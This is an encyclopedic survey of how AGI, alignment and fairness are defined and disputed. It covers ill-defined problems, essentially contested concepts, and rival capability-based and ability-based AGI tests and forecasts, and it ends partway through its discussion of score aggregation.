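# The disputed definitions of AGI, alignment and fairness in AI

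## What makes a problem ill-defined

Researchers, companies and governments use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), alignment and fairness to judge artificial intelligence (AI). Very roughly, AGI is machine intelligence as broad as a person's, an aligned system is one that does what it should, and a fair system is one that treats people and groups justly. These definitions don't specify how broad the intelligence must be, who decides what a system should do, or what counts as just. People have no agreed test for any of the three, so they often look at the same results and disagree about whether AGI has arrived and whether present systems are aligned or fair.

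Computer scientists, planners and philosophers developed much of the vocabulary for describing ill-defined problems between the 1950s and the 1970s, before the AI systems now in dispute existed. Their examples were usually chess, house design or democracy.

### Problems with a test and problems without one

*The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (McCarthy, 1956) calls a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever. Since such a test is a computation, every well-defined problem can be stated as finding an input n for which f(n) = r, given a function f and a desired result r. For example, f might return 1 when n encodes a valid proof of some conjecture.

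A well-defined problem can still be hard to solve. A machine can always try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, switching between the computations so that an endless one doesn't block the rest. This will find a solution if there is one, but if there isn't, the search never ends. McCarthy likened the method to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, McCarthy (1982) recalled writing the paper in the summer of 1952 to clarify the meaning of "problem", and admitted that the method had not looked promising even then. The criterion for a well-defined problem appears again in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document that gave the field its name.

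A chess puzzle of the "White to play and mate in two" kind is clearly well-defined. To check a proposed first move, a solver lists every legal reply by Black, usually a few dozen at most, and looks for a White move that gives checkmate after each one. The proposed move is right if White can give checkmate after every reply, and wrong otherwise. Two people can run this check and get the same answer even if they disagree about everything else.

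McCarthy thought some worthwhile problems were not like this. Their answers are only more or less satisfactory, and nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether a better one exists. Designing a good house is such a problem, and it is the main example in Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). Simon's first characteristic of a well structured problem is close to McCarthy's: a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it. He added that the solver should be able to represent all the relevant states and moves, know accurately what each action does in the real world, and need only a practical amount of computation.

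The architect has none of this at the start. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget, and in Simon's account the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. No list of options is complete, because someone may always think of another, such as a geodesic dome or a house of ice. The architect also can't reliably predict from the plans how the building will turn out. Simon noted that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though presumably he did not design them to.

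Simon explains that architects still manage to finish houses because they supply the missing structure as they work. They divide "design a house" into smaller problems, such as the floor plan, the frame and the heating system. The heating problem then has a specific test, which is whether the system keeps the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. Each piece is well structured while the architect works on it, but the whole remains ill structured. Because the pieces interfere with one another, a finished house can pass every check the architect remembers to make at the end and still violate a requirement that an earlier draft had met.

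Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even chess is ill structured when the problem is to play a whole game well. The best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so a chess program gives positions approximate scores and picks the move with the highest score, which may still lose. Simon thought it was hardly an exaggeration to say that all problems start out ill structured and become well structured only when someone formalizes them.

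That optimistic conclusion depends on having a client who can walk through the house and accept or refuse it. In the same year, two planning theorists at Berkeley, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, described public problems in which nobody holds that position, calling them "wicked" problems in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). Two of the features they listed matter for AI. First, wicked problems have no stopping rule. Planners stop because they run out of money, time or patience, never because the problem is demonstrably solved. Second, any formulation of a wicked problem already contains a choice of solution. Describing urban poverty as a lack of job skills favours training programmes, while describing it as a lack of income favours transfers. Simon's architect also discovers requirements along the way, but in Rittel and Webber's cases the parties dispute the requirements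 themselves.

A problem is ill-defined when there is no *agreed* test for telling a solution from a non-solution. This adds agreement to McCarthy's criterion, which required only that a test exist. The disputed terms in AI have many tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey that had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence two decades ago. Anyone who picks one of them and attaches a measurement to it has a well-defined problem, but people don't agree on which to pick.

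### Three faults in a word

People can fail to agree on a test because of the word they use to state the problem, and words can cause this disagreement in different ways.

The mildest fault is ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings. "Bank", a stock example used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. If one person says that the bank is a mile away and another says that it is right here, they may both be correct. This is a verbal dispute, which exists only because the parties use a word differently. They can end it by saying which sense they meant. Ambiguity does more harm when it goes unnoticed inside an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives this example: children ought not to work, and everybody is somebody's child, so nobody ought to work.

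A vague word may have only one meaning, but that meaning has no sharp boundary. The traditional example is "heap", from an ancient Greek puzzle. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make something a heap, so it seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either. That conclusion is absurd, but nobody can say at which grain the reasoning fails.

More evidence helps with some borderline cases, as when a detective who cannot tell which of two identical twins committed a murder finds a fingerprint. It does not help decide whether something is a heap, because everyone can already count the grains. The remedy for ambiguity fails too, because a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. People can, however, decide on a line for some purpose, as legislatures do with the age of majority. Such a line should not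 be judged by whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests judging it by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much of ordinary usage it preserves.

The most stubborn fault is the one that the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described. His artificial example is a sport something like skittles in which there are no points and no judges, and "the champions" are whoever plays the game best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for spin. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions, know that the others disagree, and try to win them over. Gallie thought that "art", "democracy", "social justice" and "a Christian life" work in much the same way. He gave seven conditions, which democracy illustrates:

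1. The concept is appraisive. To call a country democratic is to credit it with an achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex.
3. People can rank its parts differently without absurdity. Some put the power to remove governments first, others equal access to office, others the active participation of citizens.
4. The achievement is open: new circumstances change what counts as democratic, in ways that nobody can lay down in advance.
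5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All parties accept the authority of some original exemplar. For democracy this is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality.
7. It is at least plausible that the competition between rival uses sustains or improves the achievement.

Gallie observed in a footnote that an essentially contested concept is liable to be ambiguous at first, because its users have different descriptions in mind, and that it remains vague, because one proper use is no sure guide to the next. He also explained why clarifying the word does not end the dispute. The supporters of the speed bowlers could agree to say "fastest team" and the others "straightest team", but they would all still want to know who plays best.

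Gallie himself raised the objection that the supporters may be confused, and that the teams may be playing different games under one name. His main answer was that the teams play the same game if they all learned it from the same exemplar and are all trying to carry on what was good in it. The supposed benefit of competition was his reason for keeping the shared word. Both the common exemplar and the benefit of competition are hard to check. Gallie acknowledged this about the second, wondering whether the struggle over "democracy" was more likely to fuel conflict than to improve anything.

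Measurement cannot settle a contest of this kind, and Gallie held that no general principle can either. He still thought argument was worthwhile. In his example of rival bowling teams, a brilliant display of speed bowling may give a wavering supporter of another team good reason to switch, while staunch opponents only take notice. A court or regulator can impose a definition for its own purposes, but the losing side may obey it and still say the word means something else.

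The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron found a real example of an essentially contested concept in the Florida recount after the 2000 US presidential election. One commentator defended Al Gore's lawsuits as the rule of law in action, which meant "seeking any court in a storm". James Baker, speaking for George W. Bush's side, said the rule of law required the lawyers to go home. Both could cite a respectable tradition. Waldron also thought Gallie's phrase was clearly open to overuse, and *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (Waldron, 2021) warned against reading it as "very, very contested". A long and noisy dispute is weak evidence of essential contestedness, since simple ambiguity can also produce one.

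### Measuring a stand-in

People who need a quick verdict usually choose something to measure. An operational definition ties a word to a measurement that decides whether the word applies. Doctors use one when they treat a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) above 30 as obesity. Alan Turing did something similar for machines. As Aguilera Briones notes, he replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

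A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. Body mass index is a proxy for excess fat, and a chess program's score for a position is a proxy for the chance of winning. Proxies tend to fail in particular cases. Body mass index doesn't distinguish fat from muscle, so a heavily muscled athlete can count as obese.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Psychologists adopted the term in the 1950s, after Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They assess it indirectly, by checking whether scores agree with other measures of the same concept, predict what they should, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. An operational definition can therefore give perfectly repeatable results and still have poor validity. Checking validity also requires some shared idea of the concept.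 Everyone knows roughly what excess fat is, so a test that attributes it to a muscular athlete is clearly wrong. If two people disagree about what intelligence is, one may see an error where the other sees a correct result, and a validity study will not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

### Where the three terms came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on nanotechnology and international security. His definition, reproduced on AI Stack Exchange, covers systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. A system could meet some of these requirements and not others. It might do industrial work without matching the brain's complexity, for example, or reason well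 with general knowledge but be unable to do factory work.

The phrase spread from a later, separate coinage. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and needed a title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better, and he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. The name therefore came into wide use as a label for a research ambition, without a test for whether that ambition had been achieved. Aguilera Briones finds that the term now has several of Gallie's features. It is appraisive, complex and open to revision, and people who use it in competing ways know that they disagree. He leaves open whether they share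 an exemplar. The human mind is the natural candidate, though people who take it as their model may still disagree about whether to copy what it does or how it learns.

The worry behind "alignment" is older than the term. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who start a machine too fast for them to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the term "AI alignment" to about 2016, among researchers concerned with keeping very advanced future systems under control. Others then applied it to chatbots that follow instructions and to the effects of AI on society. Jha and colleagues call the term polysemous (having several related meanings). Speakers could resolve this apparent ambiguity by saying which sense they mean, but Jha and colleagues also argue that the different senses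 hide disagreements about values, which would remain.

Fairness comes closest to Gallie's own examples. He thought popular talk of social justice draws on two ideas, that people should get what they merit and that everyone who cooperates should have the means to a decent life. The technical debate began in American law and testing. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not use tests that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no demonstrated relation to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Meanwhile, psychologists were trying to define test bias. Anne Cleary proposed in 1968 that a test is biased if it consistently overpredicts or underpredicts a group's performance. Robert Thorndike replied in 1971 that a test could meet this criterion and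 still admit a smaller share of a group than the share that would have succeeded. Computer scientists began publishing on discrimination in data mining and machine learning around 2008, in work that became known as algorithmic fairness. Over the following decade they largely rediscovered the psychologists' criteria and the conflict between them.

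## AGI defined by what a system can do

Many later writers kept the part of Gubrud's definition about doing useful work and dropped the part about rivalling the human brain. They define AGI by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it works. This is practically appealing because people can observe results, whereas there is no agreed way to test whether a machine understands anything.

### From fooling a judge to holding a job

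Turing's imitation game, the oldest definition of this type, is a family of tests whose results depend on how long the judges have, what they may ask and how many of them the machine must fool. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes a demanding version expected for the $100,000 Loebner Prize, in which a program would have to convince half the judges that it was human during 30 minutes of free conversation, with sound and images. In a shorter test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations, according to *Artificial general intelligence* (2026).

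In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) had already concluded that the Turing test was not enough, since language models could pass some versions of it. They thought it often showed how easy people are to fool. The Loebner contests support this view because, according to *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. That is a sign of poor construct validity if the test is meant to measure intelligence.

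In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, includes paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor, as well as dishwasher and roofer's helper. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He still showed students the same list, beside the Turing test, in the slides for Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

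MIRI notes that Nilsson's test first required programs to perform the jobs, but he soon relaxed it to require only the ability to automate them, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job, but admitted that this would be a bit unfair because probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams.

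The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI, whose Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's definition in requiring systems to outperform humans rather than perform "acceptably", but more lenient in requiring only "most" work rather than his full list. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and a system might cover most of one and less than half of another. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which is a much higher bar than "most".

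Morris and colleagues saw two further problems with the Charter's wording. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. And a system seems to have economic value only if someone uses it, and a law or a wary employer could prevent that. The researchers also noted that valuable work might include physical work, but doubted that OpenAI meant this, since it had closed its robotics division in 2021.

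In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI also describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. This leaves OpenAI a lot of room to interpret the term, even though its contract with Microsoft attached consequences to AGI.

### DeepMind's grid

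Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid that rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how many tasks it does that well. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Level 0, below the five levels in the table, is for things that are not AI, such as a calculator.

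| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
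| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

The latest version, from September 2025, renames level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but keeps the placements of systems and still gives September 2023 as the time of writing. At that time the leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The empty cells therefore don't reliably show what models released in 2026 can do.

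The grid can accommodate several rival definitions. Morris and colleagues put the Charter's threshold at about level 4 and thought that Competent AGI matched most older ideas of the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they were so general, which corresponds to level 1 on the grid. Some of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is therefore about which level people mean by the term.

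The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Most people have no training in most skilled work, so a single person would fall short of "Competent" on a broad enough list of tasks. The first system to reach that level would therefore be more versatile than any individual human.

The grid defines generality in less detail. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat it as all or nothing. Morris and colleagues also don't list the tasks for the grid, leaving open which ones to include, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning new skills, are compulsory.

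Morris and colleagues still describe how a test might work. Testers could show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. They could show that it is one by adding tasks until the remaining failures are too odd to matter. This falls short of McCarthy's criterion for a well-defined problem, because no finite list of tasks can fully confirm generality. Even the negative verdict is uncertain, because Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100% and do not set it. A sceptic who finds five failures therefore can't tell whether that is enough to fail the system.

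### What "human-level" leaves open

Aguilera Briones finds at least three hidden choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts the point about tasks mathematically. Let μ be a distribution that gives each task τ a weight, B a budget of time, computing power and tools, and Π(τ, A; B) the performance of system A on the task within that budget. The generality of A is then its average performance on tasks drawn from μ:

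Gμ(A; B) = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

Suppose a system scores 0.95 on every desk task and 0.20 on every physical task. If desk tasks have 80% of the weight, its generality is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. If the two kinds of task have equal weight, the same system's generality is 0.575.

Majumdar also gives a stricter measure, the highest score that the system reaches on all but a fraction δ of tasks. This score can differ greatly depending on whether a definition requires "most tasks" or "nearly all tasks". If 80% of tasks are desk tasks and the rest are physical, δ = 0.2 allows the system to fail every physical task and still score 0.95. With δ = 0.1, at least half of the physical tasks count, and the score falls to 0.20.

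Tax preparation shows how many other choices there are, even within one occupation. The figures are invented. A system gets 97% of simple American tax returns right and 80% of complicated ones, such as those with foreign income. The median paid preparer gets 95% and 85%. Nine returns in ten are simple, both use tax software, and every return counts equally. The system scores 95.3% and the preparer 94.0%, so by this measure the system is better than a person at preparing taxes. Each row below changes only one choice.

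| Change | System | Person | Is the system good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the average adult (85% of simple returns, 30% of complicated ones) | 95.3% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Compare with the best specialists (99% and 97%) | 95.3% | 98.8% | No |
| Weight returns by fee, with complicated returns bringing in half the fees | 88.5% | 90.0% | No |
| Count only ruinous errors, per 10,000 returns | 20 | 5 | No |
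| Require the system to be cheaper | $600 a return | $250 a return | No |
| Allow it to cost up to five times as much | $600 a return | $250 a return | Yes |
| Include collecting paper receipts from the client's home | Can't do it | Can do it | No |
| Take the tax software away from the system only | 70% | 94% | No |
| Take the software away from both | 70% | 60% | Yes |

People defend opposite answers to most of these questions. On the choice of humans, *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that anyone deciding whether to deploy AI should compare it with average unaided performance, because the best human is usually not the alternative. Todd replies, in effect, that the average human isn't the alternative either, because employers hire specialists. Google DeepMind itself uses more than one comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled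 adults, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For the tax returns in the table, that is roughly the difference between comparing a system with the preparer and comparing it with the average adult.

A machine may also do a job less well than a person but more cheaply, which makes it unclear whether it counts as human-level. AI Impacts, a research group, imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If these machines do not count as human-level, AI could replace everyone without ever being human-level. If they do, many ordinary machines already qualify in their own line of work, since customers prefer their products to what a person would make.

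Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, including its tools, because users never use the bare model and developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They concede that this has an awkward consequence, which is that the same model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also want human participants to have the same tools as the system, which rules out the unequal comparison in the tax example. Todd's answer to people who think current models would be AGI with the right software around them is that building that software is a large part of the challenge, and that there is no AGI until someone has done so.

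Definitions can also disagree about a system that is able to do work but not allowed to. If the law required a human to prepare every tax return, a system that could prepare them perfectly would still do none of that work. Morris and colleagues would count it as capable anyway, but someone who reads the OpenAI Charter as requiring real economic value would not.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

A survey of AI researchers shows how much such choices can matter. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues and put two versions of the AGI question to random subsets of them.

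One subset, of 1,714 people, gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, of 774 people, gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines can meet the same standard in every occupation. Both groups were told to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

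The combined forecasts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey also produced gaps of more than sixty years. Yet full automation should come at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation.

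Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The full automation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Or respondents may have thought about adoption, although the survey told them to disregard it. A RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, makes this mistake when it describes the full automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

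Only the people who received the task version had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have allowed for wars or collapses. That seems unlikely to explain a 69-year difference. The form of the question also affected the answers, even when the definition was the same. Respondents who gave probabilities for set years put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave years for set probabilities put it 17 years away.

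These forecasts are now outdated. The 2023 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence was already 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against the following 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and that superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) had underestimated it even more.

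### Forecasts that fill in the blanks

More recent forecasters have tried to specify the choices in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel that the institute questioned in April and May 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?"), the panel's AGI must beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would make the prediction wrong.

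In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ a team of the best human researchers without AI. The panel's definition covers nearly all desk work, not just this one occupation, so a person could consistently accept both forecasts. But ability would have to spread unusually slowly from AI research to everything else. Sarma and colleagues observe that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, and that people who agree on the definition and the data still reach very different dates.

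The forecasting website Metaculus has gone furthest and turned AGI into checklists. For its question on "weakly general" AI, a single system must do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the standard of the Loebner contest's silver prize
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test
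- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Its question on "general" AI has a harder list:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions
- average 90% on exam questions from many subjects
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated both questions as forecasts and reported that the expected wait had fallen from about 50 years to about five.

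Forecasters can use checklists like these to see what they are predicting, but the criteria reflect what the question's writer thought was hard at the time. A system might do most office work and still not count as weakly general because nobody had tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model car task also brings back physical work, which Morris and colleagues deliberately left out.

### Preparation or generality

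The main objection to all these definitions is that a system can perform well because of how its makers prepared it, while having little general ability. Chess is the standard example. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not readily apply that skill to anything else unless people substantially reprogrammed it. The paper compares such reprogramming to performing brain surgery on a person each time a new sort of task comes up.

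Exams that work well for people can mislead when a machine takes them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis explains that designers of human tests assume everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. Someone who passes an accountancy exam can probably also cope with a client whose papers are in a mess, but a program trained on thousands of past exams may not be able to. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to keep test questions private for this reason.

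Even a long list of tasks may not show that a system has general intelligence. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best specialised programs of its day, and argues that it would lack general intelligence because it would not necessarily apply what it learned in one field to another. With enough specialised parts, such a system could pass any list of tasks that its makers had seen beforehand. Nilsson didn't want machines to pass his employment test that way. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he argued against special-purpose systems and for "educable" ones that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do.

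The reply is that a system's results are what matter to users and the economy. A taxpayer wants a correct return at a reasonable price, whether the system reasoned from the law or had seen ten thousand similar returns. A tax preparer who loses work to the system loses it either way. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* makes a version of this argument, reasoning that developers mostly want systems that do economically useful work, so a test should measure that work. Morris and colleagues' definition also answers part of the objection, because it counts learning new skills among the tasks. A system that relied on preparation alone would fail if testers asked it to learn a skill they had invented after its training ended.

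Which side is right depends largely on how the verdict will be used. A person buying a tax return needs to know only how well the system does on this year's returns. An economist predicting which occupations the system will take over next, or a tax office wondering how it will perform when Congress rewrites the rules, has to extrapolate to untested work, so the source of the good results matters a great deal.

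## AGI defined by mental abilities or by learning

A system's past results are weak evidence of how it will do on untested tasks. Some researchers therefore define AGI by the mental abilities behind the results, others by how efficiently a system learns, and a few by a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate. They all still have to test behaviour, but they choose tests that should give some indication of how the system will do on other tasks.

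### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", which roughly means how many kinds of thinking it can do and how well. The paper's list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving many people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as remembering a short list of digits. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, at least implicitly.

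One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and movement, and based their ten on the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

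| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
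| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil; don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score of 57% is a poor guide to present systems. A year later, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought that storing long-term memories would take a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of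 2030.

A score for each ability is useful because it shows where a system is weak, but only if each test isolates the right ability. Some reasoning tests may give low scores to models that reason well enough but misperceive the puzzles. GPT-5 lost points for induction, which means working out a rule from examples, because it did badly on visual puzzles. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the same problems as text. They also describe an engineer who enlarged the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, without changing their logic, and found that models did much worse.

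Memory is harder to judge. Suppose a system writes down what each customer tells it and reads the file before the next conversation. It can then recall last week's address, which is the kind of recall the memory test measures. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions". They argue that searching a database is no substitute for learning from experience, and that keeping everything in working memory fails on jobs that take weeks. A defender of the system could reply that people also rely on written records, such as diaries. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition lets evaluators choose the memory conditions, the weights and how to adapt human tests to machines. Two careful evaluators could therefore give the same system scores up to ten points apart, depending only on how they treat the customer file.

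### DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues would presumably accept the customer file, since they judge a system, including its built-in tools, by what it accomplishes rather than how. Their framework for Google DeepMind also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

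The two lists overlap only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics ten points, but Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind don't list it as a faculty of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed ten points, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

DeepMind's protocol has three stages. Evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of adults, and then calculate what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentiles, with no total score. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. But their own framework still lacked some of the tests it needed. The profiles in the paper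 are of hypothetical systems, and in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

A yes-or-no verdict still needs a rule for reading the profile. One possible rule is to require a score above the human median on all ten faculties, which Burnell and colleagues describe as matching at least half of the sample. This is stricter than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the real share is higher. But even with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be only about one in eleven.

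### How to add up abilities

A single total also depends on how the ability scores are combined. A system that scores 60% on all ten abilities and one that scores 100% on six and 0% on four both have an arithmetic mean of 60%, so they are equally close to AGI by the method of Hendrycks and colleagues. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 60% for the first system but 0% for the second, because a single zero makes the product zero.

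Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for missing abilities. He uses a family of averages instead. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, the overall score is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages the results for all p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58, the arithmetic mean he starts from, to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

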